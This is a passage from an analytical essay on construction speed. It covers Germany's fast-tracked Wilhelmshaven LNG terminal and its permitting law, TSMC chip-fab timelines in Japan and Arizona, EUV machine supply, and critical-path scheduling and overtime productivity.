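| LNG Acceleration Act takes effect | June 1 | 27 |
| Authority approves the pipeline | August 19 | 106 |
| State agency gives final approval for the jetty | October 4 | 152 |
| Jetty opens | November 15 | 194 |
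| State agency permits the ship's wastewater discharge | December 16 | 225 |
| Opening ceremony | December 17 | 226 |
| Terminal goes into service | December 21 | 230 |

Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the project a world record. The Federal Chancellor's *Liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminal opens in Wilhelmshaven* gives the time as "less than 200 days from planning to commissioning", which is wrong, because 226 days passed between the first pile and the ceremony alone. The official figure probably comes from the jetty, which took 194 days according to Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time*. The 168 working days given for the whole Shanghai project likewise covered only part of it.

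The terminal ramped up quickly, delivering about 4 billion cubic meters of gas in its first year, or 80% of the annual capacity the government had announced.

Much of the terminal existed before 2022. The ship, the *Höegh Esperanza*, was already in service with a Norwegian company, and the government chartered it in July. The port had a jetty for other cargo, so the builders added a new berth to it. According to OGE's *First German LNG Terminal to Open in Wilhelmshaven* (2022), a press release from the three companies involved, the new pipeline had to run only 26 kilometers to reach the national grid at Etzel, which also has underground gas storage. Some of the paperwork for the application existed too, including a study of underwater noise from March 2021, almost a year before the invasion.

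The remaining work was still a serious marine construction project, with 194 piles and about 14,000 metric tons of steel. But Germany did not need to build the ship or a national pipeline network, which would have taken the longest.

### What the LNG Acceleration Act changed

Parliament passed the Act in May 2022, and it applied only to listed projects. As amended in July 2023, the list in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2022) has eight floating terminals and three onshore ones at five ports, plus their pipelines. The Act declared all of them necessary and in the overriding public interest, so the permitting authorities no longer decided whether a project was needed.

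The biggest change was to the environmental impact assessment, a formal study of a project's effects on which the public can comment. Authorities had to skip it for floating terminals, their port works and their connecting pipelines if faster approval could help avert a gas crisis. Onshore terminals still needed one. When authorities skipped the assessment, they had to publish the draft decision and their reasons, but for only four days.

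The Act also cut the time for objections. Under the ordinary assessment rules, the public has a month to inspect the documents and another month to comment. The Act shortened each period to a week for the exempt projects and made a public hearing optional. Builders could start before they had submitted a complete application. Authorities could wait up to two years after approval to decide how a builder should compensate for damage to nature, and the builder then had three more years to begin compensating.

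Opponents could still sue, but a lawsuit no longer stopped work automatically. They had one month to ask for a suspension, and the Federal Administrative Court was the only court to hear the case. Most of these provisions expired in mid-2025.

### How much time the Act saved

The first pile went in almost four weeks before the Act took effect, so the Act did not get construction started. The port company had applied on April 25 to begin the berth early under a provision of Germany's ordinary water law, and NLWKN, the state agency for water and coastal protection, agreed four days later. The decision, NLWKN's *Zulassung des vorzeitigen Beginns der Massnahme 1 vom 29.04.2022* (2022), is 59 pages long, so the agency's staff had presumably started on it before the application arrived. Some of the supporting studies were still drafts. The agency could revoke the permission at any time, and the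 company had to commit to restoring the site if the final decision went against it.

The Act mattered more for the port works, where the agency dropped the assessment. NLWKN's *Vermerk zur Gewährung der Ausnahme von den Anforderungen* (2022), issued in September, explains that an assessment would have taken several months, and the ship was due in early December. Even a few weeks' delay would have defeated the purpose.

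The company building the pipeline applied for approval on April 29, and the authority at first planned a full assessment. It dropped the assessment when the Act took effect and approved the pipeline on August 19, 16 weeks after the application. Crews started that month and finished in December, just in time for the ship. If an assessment had added three or four months, the first gas would probably have arrived in the spring of 2023, after the winter it was meant for. The authority might have avoided part of that delay by letting crews start early, as NLWKN did at the jetty.

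### Objections and court rulings

The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH) filed a formal objection to the early start on May 4, the day before the first pile was driven (Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2022)). It said the work threatened harbor porpoises and a protected underwater habitat, and that officials had approved it without disclosing the necessary papers. Robert Habeck, the economy minister and a member of the Green party, replied that without the terminals Germany could not guarantee its gas supply if Russian deliveries stopped, and that DUH's case would increase dependence on Putin (DW's *Habeck* (2022)).

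In an open letter that month, seven environmental organizations made the broader criticism that the law would create too much import capacity and endanger Germany's climate targets, according to Junge Welt's *Umweltschützer kritisieren LNG-Gesetz* (2022).

Lawyers disputed whether the exemption was legal. European Union law lets a country exempt "a specific project" from assessment in exceptional cases, and critics including the law professor Martin Kment argued that Germany had exempted a whole category of projects. Ziehm (2023) called large parts of the Act contrary to EU law in a legal opinion that DUH published.

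The Federal Administrative Court disagreed in June 2023. It held in *Planfeststellung einer LNG-Anbindungsleitung* (2023) that the exemption was lawful because authorities had to check for each project whether faster approval would help avert a crisis. The plaintiff wanted the authority to limit the Wilhelmshaven pipeline to green hydrogen and its derivatives from 2033 at the latest, not to stop the project, but the court refused. The court also upheld the exemption that day in a case about the pipeline from Brunsbüttel. In 2025 it dismissed a suit against an onshore terminal at Stade, according to S&P Global's *Germany's HEH on track to start onshore LNG terminal in 2027* (2025).

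The court ruled for the government on the exemption, but only after the Wilhelmshaven terminal had been running for six months. The opposite ruling would have come too late to prevent construction.

### Later terminals under the same law

Scholz called the pace at Wilhelmshaven "the new German pace". Floating terminals at Lubmin and Brunsbüttel followed in early 2023, but later ones took much longer.

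At Mukran, on the Baltic island of Rügen, the first ship began operating in February 2024, and commercial operation started that September, according to Enerdata. The second floating terminal at Wilhelmshaven had the same exemption from assessment as the first, but it began commercial operation 32 months after the first, on August 29, 2025, according to Deutsche Energy Terminal's *WHV02* (2025). It received its discharge permit in March 2024, so that permit did not cause the final delay.

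The floating terminal at Stade took even longer, opening on November 16, 2026, instead of in December 2023 as the government had planned. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Katherina Reiche eröffnet LNG-Terminal in Stade* attributes the delay to a dispute between two companies. Deutsche Energy Terminal, the state-owned operator, said that its contractor had not proved that the equipment on the jetty was complete. The contractor said that the equipment was complete and that it was owed money, according to Hansa's *LNG terminal in Stade on the brink of collapse*. The terminal ship had been ready since March 2024. In November 2025 the operator took over the remaining work.

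At the opening, economy minister Katherina Reiche defended the program's overall speed, saying that "four terminals in less than four years" showed how quickly Germany can act (LNG Industry's *DET commissions fourth LNG terminal*). That is a fair description of the federally owned terminals, but it is an average of one a year under a law that had helped produce the first in nine months. The same law applied at Stade, but there was less urgency, and a contract dispute can take longer than an environmental assessment.

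The warning about excess capacity has also proved fairly accurate. gCaptain reports that several hastily set up European terminals have struggled with high running costs. The company behind the Mukran terminal ended its charter of one of its two ships, complaining that the state-owned operator was selling capacity too cheaply.

### Four ways to shorten approval

An exemption removes a check. Parallel review keeps the checks but runs them at the same time, or alongside design and land purchase. Under conditional approval, the builder starts work at its own risk before the authorities finish checking. Some builders go further and build while the permit is still in dispute.

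Hanford and Oak Ridge were exempt in practice, since no outside regulator reviewed the plants and the Army could take the land at Hanford. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai used parallel review, which Lingang now offers other companies as a service. Tesla's factory near Berlin had conditional approval, with provisional permits until the month it opened. xAI built first at both Colossus sites and went to court over the turbines later. Wilhelmshaven was mainly a case of exemption, although crews drove the first piles into the seabed under a conditional approval.

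The time each method saves depends on the critical path. Removing a three-month check saves three months only if nothing else would have delayed construction during that time. If the steel takes just as long to arrive, the exemption saves no time. Running reviews in parallel can save nearly as much time as an exemption while keeping the checks. Two three-month reviews run at the same time take three months, provided that the agencies have enough staff and neither review needs the other's result.

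A less obvious drawback of conditional approval is that, once the piles are in the ground, refusing the final permit means telling the owner to pull them out. The owner has formally accepted that risk, but the authority knows how much money a refusal would waste. Building before the final permit also creates the risk that a court stops the plant after customers have come to depend on it.

### The share of lead time that permits take

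Tesla's factories give a rough measure of how much time permits take. In Germany, the six months before ground-breaking made up 21% of the 28 months from announcement to first deliveries. In Shanghai, the wait for a construction permit, which included time spent buying the land, was at most a quarter of the lead time. Without its six-month wait, the German factory would have taken about as long as the one in Texas, and still much longer than the one in Shanghai. Removing permit delays might have saved more time if the final approval also held up the German opening.

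Permits can take a far larger share of the time for large projects that need a full federal environmental review in the United States. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that reviews completed between 2010 and 2018 had taken a median of three and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a range of one to three years for building a power station or high-technology factory. If the review and construction did not overlap, a project with the median review would spend between 54% and 78% of its time on that review. This is an upper range, because companies can design and raise money during a review, and because agencies require a full review for only a small share of projects.

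The European Commission found in 2022 that permits for wind farms could take as long as nine years. Building a wind farm takes a year or two, so permits can account for most of a project's total time. In 2023 the EU generally limited permitting for renewable energy projects on land to two years, or one year in areas that governments designate in advance.

Permits therefore take up a large part of the lead time for some power projects but a modest part for the car factories. An average across all industrial building would hide that difference.

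### Recent measures in the United States

In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for a full environmental review and one year for a shorter one. In April 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures that cut those times to about 28 and 14 days for many energy and mining projects on federal land. It approved the first project, the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah, after an 11-day review. But the site had old mine workings, and approval is only the first step toward producing uranium.

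In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, and on the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. The order combined exemption with parallel review. It directed agencies to find kinds of work they could exempt from environmental review, to use an existing program that coordinates permits on a public timetable, and to open federal land for construction.

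These measures can shorten only the approvals that the federal government controls. A data center on private land often needs no federal environmental review. xAI got its air permits from a county and a state, and the long wait for a grid connection depends mainly on utilities.

### What review catches

The *Höegh Esperanza* uses chlorine to keep algae and mussels out of its pipes and releases the treated seawater next to the Wadden Sea, a World Heritage site. Australian authorities had earlier refused to let the ship operate at its intended site in Australia because of this discharge, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *LNG-Standort Wilhelmshaven* (2026). The group campaigns on the issue and is a party to the dispute, but the refusal is evidence that a review can reveal a fault serious enough to stop a project.

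Germany did review the discharge, but very late. Three weeks before the ship arrived, it had neither an operating permit nor a discharge permit, and about 300 citizens had objected (Deutsche Umwelthilfe, *Alternativer Erörterungstermin* (2022)). NLWKN issued the discharge permit on December 16, when the ship was at the jetty and the chancellor was due the next day. The permit runs until the end of 2043 (Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2023)). In March 2023 a parliamentary committee called for a quick conversion of the ship and provided money for it, but Deutsche Umwelthilfe says the ship was still using chlorine in July 2026.

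An environmental assessment might not have changed this, because the discharge needed its own permit anyway and the agency granted it. But an earlier decision would have left time to convert the ship or charter another. The second ship at Wilhelmshaven has used ultrasound to clean its pipes, so an alternative existed.

In May 2026, a court found a different fault in plans for an onshore terminal at Wilhelmshaven. The site is a bird reserve, and the court suspended the land-use plan because the city had not properly secured the replacement habitat. The LNG Acceleration Act had let authorities postpone compensation for the exempt projects until after approval, so the same fault would not necessarily have delayed a floating terminal.

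Delay also carried a risk, because a winter gas shortage could have hurt a great many people. In its first year, the Wilhelmshaven terminal delivered an average of about a billion cubic meters of gas every three months, between 1 and 2% of Germany's annual consumption. Germany got through the winter of 2022–23 without rationing gas, and would probably have done so without those deliveries. Nobody could know that in the summer of 2022, so the exemption was a reasonable precaution. The case for it was weaker by 2023, when the same exemption went to terminals that opened two or three years later.

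Some useful checks take little time. The permit for the first piles was issued in four days, and it required the builders to scare porpoises away before pile-driving, start each day with gentler blows and pay for an on-site environmental supervisor. NLWKN could set those conditions quickly partly because the study of underwater noise was already a year old.

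## Chip factories: a facility that has resisted compression

The most complicated part of the Wilhelmshaven terminal was a ship that already existed, but an advanced chip factory, or fab, has no ready-made equivalent. Its builder has to bring in a thousand or more machines from many suppliers and get them to work as a single process, which costs far more than putting up the building and can take just as long.

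### What goes inside

A fab makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, by building up and etching away patterned layers in hundreds or thousands of steps. The patterns are so fine that dust or a slight vibration can spoil them, so the work is done in a clean room, an airtight space with filtered air. Three of the four levels in an Intel fab support the clean room, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. Engineers control vibration by stiffening the frame, keeping heavy utility equipment away from the clean room, mounting pipes on springs and putting the chipmaking machines on special bases, according to STRUCTURE magazine.

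Separate systems supply ultrapure water, gases and chemicals. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, according to an estimate cited in *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

Semiconductor Digest reported figures for a large fab from Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte. The building costs $4–6 billion out of a total of more than $20 billion. It holds about 2,000 machines with an average of 50 connections each, or roughly 100,000 in all. Crews can work on many machines at once, but engineers cannot test a machine until its connections are right.

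Once the machines run, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. This is slow because a wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced process. An adjustment to an early step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, so engineers may not know for months whether a correction worked.

If a fab needs six rounds of correction, each with three months of processing and three weeks of analysis, ramp-up takes about 22 months. Instant analysis would cut that to 18 months, while halving the rounds would cut it to 11. AI would therefore help much more by making better guesses about what to change than by analyzing the results faster.

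Real fabs can beat this hypothetical schedule. Engineers overlap experiments, test short stretches of the process separately and move priority wafers to the front of the queue at each machine. They also save time by copying a process that already works elsewhere.

### Kumamoto and Arizona, date by date

The Taiwanese company TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer of advanced chips. Its first fabs in Kumamoto, Japan, and Phoenix, Arizona, were built at about the same time, and commentators often contrast the fast Japanese project with the slow American one.

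Taipei Times (2024) reported that TSMC's contractor, Kajima, broke ground in Kumamoto in April 2022 and finished the outer walls in December 2023. Mass production began in December 2024, according to TrendForce. In Arizona, construction started around April 2021. TSMC held a ceremony for the first machines there on December 6, 2022 (TSMC, 2022), and by then it had also started building a second fab next door.

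| Milestone | Kumamoto, first fab | Arizona, first fab | Arizona, second fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip generation | 12–28 nanometers | 4 nanometers | 3 nanometers |
| Construction starts | April 2022 | about April 2021 | by December 2022 |
| Building finished | December 2023 (outer walls) | – | 2025 |
| First machines arrive | about December 2023 | December 2022 | fourth quarter of 2026 (planned) |
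| Volume production | December 2024 | fourth quarter of 2024 | second half of 2027 (target) |
| Months from start to first machines | 20 | 20 | 46–48 |
| Months from start to volume production | 32 | 42–44 | 55–60 |

The sizes in nanometers are names for generations of technology, and smaller numbers mean newer and more difficult processes.

The first fabs in Kumamoto and Arizona both received machines about 20 months after construction began. Kumamoto then took 12 months to reach volume production, while Arizona took 22 to 24. The deliveries may not be fully comparable, because TSMC showed only six machines at its Arizona ceremony and the rest of that building may have been less ready than Kumamoto's. Even so, the dates suggest that most of Arizona's extra time was spent fitting out the plant and getting it to work.

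Kumamoto's reputation for speed also rests partly on comparing periods that are measured differently. The Daily Tribune compares the fab's 20 months of construction with the three years a chip plant usually takes, but mass production did not begin for another year. TSMC officially opened the fab in February 2024, ten months before mass production.

TSMC's Arizona factory was less late than its reputation suggests. In December 2022, TSMC planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it delayed the start to 2025, but production began in the last quarter of 2024.

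### Why Arizona took longer

A shortage of skilled workers is a plausible explanation for these dates. When TSMC announced the delay in 2023, its chairman, Mark Liu, said the company might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan (Gordon, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*, 2023). Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, later said TSMC had brought half of its construction workers from Texas (The Star, *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan*, 2025). Disputes with labor unions added to the trouble.

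In Kumamoto, Kajima hired 7,000 workers from all over Japan. A job that normally paid 30,000 yen paid 50,000 at the fab. Construction ran around the clock, and neighbors called the site the "nightless castle". Engineers led by experienced TSMC staff from Taiwan then installed the machines in four shifts a day. Kajima also worked around the clock on snowy Hokkaido for Rapidus, a Japanese chip startup. Fortune (2024) reported that the company covered much of that site with heated tents so that work could continue all winter.

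The manufacturing process is an equally plausible cause. Kumamoto makes older chips that TSMC had produced for years, while Arizona's process has more steps and needs more advanced machines. In Arizona, TSMC was also copying an existing process, and the fab now has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). But with only two fabs to compare, nobody can separate the effect of a harder process from that of a less experienced workforce.

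Permits are a weaker explanation for this gap, because most of it opened up after the first machines arrived. Permits did slow the project, though. Wei complained that every step needed a permit and then took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post. Arizona also lacked rules for building chip plants, so TSMC paid experts to work them out with the local government. The work produced 18,000 rules and cost $35 million.

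TSMC's Kumamoto fab had advantages before construction began. Sony, which owns part of the fab and buys its chips, had made image sensors in the area for two decades. The local town had set the land aside in 2018 in case Sony wanted to expand. Sony helped TSMC secure water, electricity, engineers and permits, and the government agreed to pay about half of the roughly $8 billion cost.

### Thirty years of build times

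VerWey's study covers 635 greenfield fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020. The fabs took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. This average excludes permits and design work before construction.

| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 22 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | 23 |
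| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The slowest region took only a third longer than the fastest, despite large differences in wages, regulation and working hours. VerWey gives only averages, which vary less than individual projects, so some fabs must have been faster than the table suggests. At least one Japanese fab took 19 months or less.

Build times have not fallen steadily with experience either. In Taiwan, the average rose from 610 days in the 1990s to 703 in the 2000s, then fell to 642 in the 2010s. China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the United States' rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Fabs became much more complex over this period, so builders may have become faster at the same work even where the average stayed flat.

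A fab's size seems to affect its construction time less than one might expect. China's 32 largest fabs, each able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took an average of 655 days, less than the average for all Chinese fabs. Builders can probably install extra machines of the same kind in parallel, so a bigger fab needs more workers but not much more time.

By VerWey's measure, Kumamoto was not especially fast, though the building perhaps went up quickly for its size. It took 32 months to reach mass production. Even if some production began at the official opening, that was 22 months after ground-breaking, compared with the Japanese average of 19.

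The fastest recent fab with a published time is a very large one in Taiwan, which Blaschitz said took about 20 months. He put the usual time at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, counting from permitting and design to the first wafers. He attributed Taiwan's speed mainly to experience. Its builders can work from drawings with half the usual detail because they do the same job every day. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction.

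Both explanations probably matter. In VerWey's figures for the 2010s, American fabs took about nine months longer than Taiwanese ones after construction began. That is about half of Blaschitz's 18-month gap, so permits and design would account for the other half. The two sets of figures cover different fabs, so this split is approximate.

Even a country that builds fabs quickly can take years to start one. SK Hynix, a South Korean chipmaker, chose a site at Yongin in February 2019. By early 2024 it had postponed ground-breaking more than five times, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Opening Ceremony of TSMC Kumamoto Plant on the 24th*. Problems with the water supply and disputes over the environmental assessment and land payments delayed the project, and the expected opening slipped to 2027.

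### The newest fabs

TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the company doesn't expect volume production until the second half of 2027. As of July 2026, the first machines were due in the last quarter of the year, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). After that, TSMC has to raise the yield, and its customers have to check that their designs work on the new line.

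Some of this delay was a choice. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that TSMC had moved the date up from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner. If TSMC could speed up in response to demand, the 2028 schedule was not the fastest it could manage, and the five years this fab will have taken are a poor guide to the shortest possible time to build one.

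The third Arizona fab is not on a record schedule either. TSMC broke ground in spring 2025 (Evertiq, 2025) and plans to move in the first machines in September 2027. That is about 29 months, compared with 20 for the first fab on the same campus.

TSMC built its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, quickly, but the second was delayed. The company had planned to start construction by the end of 2024. In June 2025, Wei told reporters that the first fab had worsened local traffic so much that a 10-to-15-minute drive took almost an hour, and that construction of the second would wait until the roads improved, according to Fortune (2025). A Japanese official questioned that explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's second Japanese fab reportedly delayed, mass production pushed to 2029*, and Wei said the timing would also depend on demand.

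Plans for other fabs provide little evidence of a faster way to build them. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, without giving a production date. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's proposed Texas fab would start production in 2031, with most of the $14 billion for tools and equipment budgeted for 2030. Elon Musk's Terafab, a chip-factory project in a neighboring county, will show that fabs can be built faster only if it starts making chips quickly.

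### The limit on lithography machines

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States expects, in an online essay, that AI will raise the growth rate of chip production by only 20 to 30%. The essay assumes an AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer expects this AI to design fabs, schedule construction and diagnose defects far faster than people do, but to shorten construction by only three to six months. Wafers would still take months to process, new equipment would still need weeks or months of test runs, and fabs would still need machines that are hard to make.

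The scarcest of these machines print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. ASML (2026) says it can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. The engineer gives the lead time as 12 to 18 months, including four or five for final assembly. More than half of the wait is therefore time spent making parts, such as precision optics, or queueing. AI can help plan this work, but ASML's suppliers would also need new equipment and time to expand.

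This is a good argument against expecting chip production to multiply within a year or two, but it is a much weaker guide to how fast someone could build a single fab. An owner with priority could have its machines delivered first, at the expense of other fabs, just as Hanford got scarce materials during the war.

Part of the queue would also disappear if the number of machines grew faster than orders. ASML plans to raise its EUV capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028, which would bring it to about 110 machines a year. The engineer wrote that going from 65 to more than 200 within two years would be a reason to reconsider. At 30% a year, that increase would take a little over four years.

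The planned expansion is still large compared with the effect that the essay predicts. The essay assumes that leading-edge chip capacity now grows by 14% a year. It estimates, as an acknowledged guess, that AI, even with capable robots, would raise this rate by 20 to 30%, to about 17 or 18%. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of EUV machines delivered, increasing deliveries by 30% in each of two years would raise capacity growth to about 16% in 2027 and 18% in 2028. ASML would thus achieve roughly the same acceleration without such an AI. The calculation ignores retired machines and other bottlenecks, but it suggests that 20 to 30% is too low a limit on the acceleration that very capable AI could achieve.

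For now, orders are growing faster than supply. ASML said in October 2026 that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and even 2030 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). ASML had begun building a second major campus in September. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* estimated that TSMC might get 38 of these machines in 2027 but would need about 45.

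### What car factories and data centers leave out

Kajima finished the Kumamoto building in 20 months, and mass production started 32 months after ground-breaking. If Kajima had finished in eight months, about as fast as Tesla's builders in Shanghai, mass production could have started after 20 months, provided the machines and the workers to install them were ready. Cutting the building time by 60% would have cut the total by less than 40%. On that schedule, the owner of a fab that uses EUV machines would have had to order them four to ten months before ground-breaking.

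The later stages have no close equivalent in Shanghai or Memphis. A fault on a car assembly line usually shows up within hours or days, so engineers can correct many faults in the three months it takes to process a single wafer. At Colossus, the suppliers tested each rack of computers before shipping it. Chip machines also arrive tested, but engineers can only find out whether a thousand of them work together by sending wafers through them.

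The data center records also leave out the time needed to build the fabs that made the chips. This omission has little effect on an estimate for one data center, as long as existing fabs have chips to sell. But if the industry wanted several times as many chips as those fabs could make, it would have to wait for new fabs.

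## What speed costs: extra crews, overlapping work and rework

Even with high wages and round-the-clock shifts, the Kumamoto fab took a year to get from finished walls to mass production. Extra money shortens a project only if it goes to the right tasks. In the late 1950s, engineers at DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed a method for choosing those tasks.

### The critical path method

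DuPont had overlapped design and construction at Hanford without any scheduling method like the critical path method (CPM). *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) dates the method's beginnings to December 1956. Morgan Walker worked for DuPont and James Kelley for Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer.

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a method in which planners first list every task and ask what must come before it, what must come after it and what can happen at the same time. A computer then goes through the list twice. Working forward, it finds the earliest time each task can start, once all the tasks it depends on are done. Working backward from the finish date, it finds the latest time each task can end without delaying the project. A task is critical if it needs all the time between its earliest start and latest end,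 and any spare time is called float.

Each task has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, the shortest possible at any cost. Kelley and Walker usually assumed that the cost rises in a straight line as the task is shortened from its normal duration to its crash duration.

The time-cost problem is to choose the duration of every task so that the project ends by a given date *T* at the lowest total cost. If a task has normal duration *D*, crash duration *d* and a cost *c* for each week saved, shortening it to *y* weeks costs *c* × (*D* − *y*). The planner minimizes the sum of these costs, keeping each *y* between *d* and *D* and starting no task before the tasks it depends on have ended. Solving the problem for different finish dates gives a curve of the lowest cost for each project length. The curve gets steeper as the project gets shorter, because the planner uses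 the cheapest ways to save time first.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is building a small factory with these tasks. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Normal duration (weeks) | Crash duration (weeks) | Cost per week saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 8 | 6 | $2 million |
| Shell | 12 | 8 | $1 million |
| Fit-out | 16 | 10 | $3 million |
| Power connection | 30 | 22 | $5 million |
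| Commissioning | 6 | 4 | $4 million |

Foundations, shell and fit-out run in sequence and take 36 weeks. Work on the power connection starts on the same day as the foundations and takes 30 weeks. Commissioning needs both the finished plant and the power, and it takes another six weeks, so the factory opens after 42 weeks. The power connection has six weeks of float, meaning it could finish that much later without delaying the opening. Spending $40 million to shorten it first would therefore not open the factory any sooner.

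| Task shortened | Weeks saved | Cost of each week | Build time (weeks) | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42 | $0 |
| Shell, from 12 weeks to 8 | 4 | $1 million | 38 | $4 million |
| Foundations, from 8 to 6 | 2 | $2 million | 36 | $8 million |
| Commissioning, from 6 to 4 | 2 | $4 million | 34 | $16 million |
| Fit-out, from 16 to 10, and power, from 30 to 24 | 6 | $8 million | 28 | $64 million |

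Commissioning comes before fit-out in this table, although cutting a week from fit-out costs less. Once the owner has shortened the shell and the foundations, construction takes 30 weeks, the same as the power connection, so shortening fit-out alone would leave a finished plant waiting for electricity. The owner would have to cut a week from both fit-out and the power connection, which costs $8 million in total, while cutting a week from commissioning costs $4 million.

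The same rule works for a project with hundreds of tasks. At each step, the planner looks for the cheapest set of tasks to shorten that includes at least one from every critical path. Kelley and Walker found these sets with an algorithm for flows through a network. Computing one schedule with 1,600 tasks took three and a half hours.

This factory cannot be built in less than 28 weeks, because at that point the foundations, shell, fit-out and commissioning are all at their crash durations. The power connection could still be shortened from 24 weeks to 22, but that would cost $10 million without opening the factory any sooner. An owner who crashed every activity would pay $74 million for the same opening date.

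A crashed schedule is also easier to disrupt. At the normal pace, the utility could connect the power six weeks late without delaying the opening. On any schedule of 36 weeks or less, a delay to either the construction work or the power connection delays the opening. When an engineer from Boeing asked whether a new critical path might replace the old one as a schedule shrinks, Walker answered that the old path stays critical and others become critical too.

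As more paths become critical, the merge bias that GAO warns about grows, and average durations become a worse guide. Suppose the construction work and the power connection are each equally likely, independently, to take 22 weeks or 26. Each takes 24 weeks on average, but commissioning has to wait for both, which takes 25 weeks on average. Kelley and Walker made this criticism of PERT, the system the US Navy was using to schedule its Polaris missile program. PERT used average durations, so its dates came out too early.

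### What DuPont's tests found

DuPont first tried the method on plans for a $10 million chemical plant. Six engineers divided the construction into 393 jobs and estimated a normal and a crash duration for each. They calculated that the plant could open two months earlier at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for 1% more in variable direct costs. The second two months added so little cost because only about 10% of the jobs were critical.

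This result was only calculated, because DuPont did not run the project on the team's schedule. Kelley and Walker also suggested that the two free months might reflect rough estimates or padding in the original plan. Even so, the computer found only seven of the 156 deliveries to be critical, and DuPont's regular schedulers had left three of those seven off their own list of critical deliveries, so a manager using that list to hurry the project would have pressed some of the wrong suppliers.

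After planning a second construction project this way, DuPont tried the method on maintenance in a working plant. Its factory in Louisville made a chemical that could explode by itself, so crews could do little maintenance without stopping production. With the method, the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly because of better analysis. The planners expected to reach 78 hours by speeding up the critical jobs. About two-thirds of the expected saving therefore came from putting the work in a better order, before DuPont paid anyone to work faster.

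### Long hours

Longer hours are the easiest way to crash a task, and they work well for a few weeks.

The best-known figures come from *Scheduled Overtime Effect on Construction Projects* (1980), published by Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. The study compares the hours crews actually worked with a fixed standard for each job, on projects where everyone worked overtime for a long period. The table gives one worker's weekly output, measured in hours of work at the normal pace, so a normal week yields 40.

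| Weeks since overtime began | 50-hour week | 60-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 46.3 | 54.0 |
| 3–4 | 45.0 | 51.6 |
| 5–6 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| 7–8 | 40.0 | 42.6 |
| 9–10 | 37.6 | 39.6 |

By the ninth week of a 60-hour schedule, a person gets slightly less done per week than one working 40 hours. If overtime earns double pay, each unit of work then costs about twice as much as usual.

On these figures, a crew on a 60-hour week would finish an eight-week task in about 6.3 weeks, for 58% more in wages. That may be worth it for a critical task. But if output then stayed at the level of weeks nine and ten, a 50-week job would take almost 49 weeks, and wages would nearly double.

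In the Business Roundtable's own table, a crew working 60-hour weeks is 72 hours ahead of a 40-hour crew after eight weeks, almost two normal weeks, and then loses less than half an hour of that lead each week. The table therefore does not support the Roundtable's conclusion that keeping up a 60-hour week for more than about two months makes a project finish later than a 40-hour week would. A crew on 50 hours gains less and would lose its whole lead around week 20.

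Later studies agree that long hours reduce efficiency but leave the size of the loss uncertain. The Construction Industry Institute's literature review, *Effects of Scheduled Overtime on Labor Productivity* (1990), found a loss in all but one of its sources. For a 1994 report with the same title, Thomas and Raynar collected 121 weeks of data from four industrial projects with good labor relations. The journal version, *Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity* (1997), puts the loss at 10 to 15% for weeks of 50 and 60 hours. That is close to Business Roundtable's figures for the first month but far below those for the third. With a 15% loss, a 60-hour week still produces as much as 51 hours at normal efficiency.

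Thomas and Raynar found that disruptions became more frequent as crews worked more days a week, and concluded that managers could not deliver materials, tools, equipment and information fast enough. If they are right, an owner with better logistics could avoid much of the lost productivity. Fatigue probably adds to the loss on long jobs. On one project with a 70-hour week, a single Sunday off raised performance from 86% of the standard to 99% the following week.

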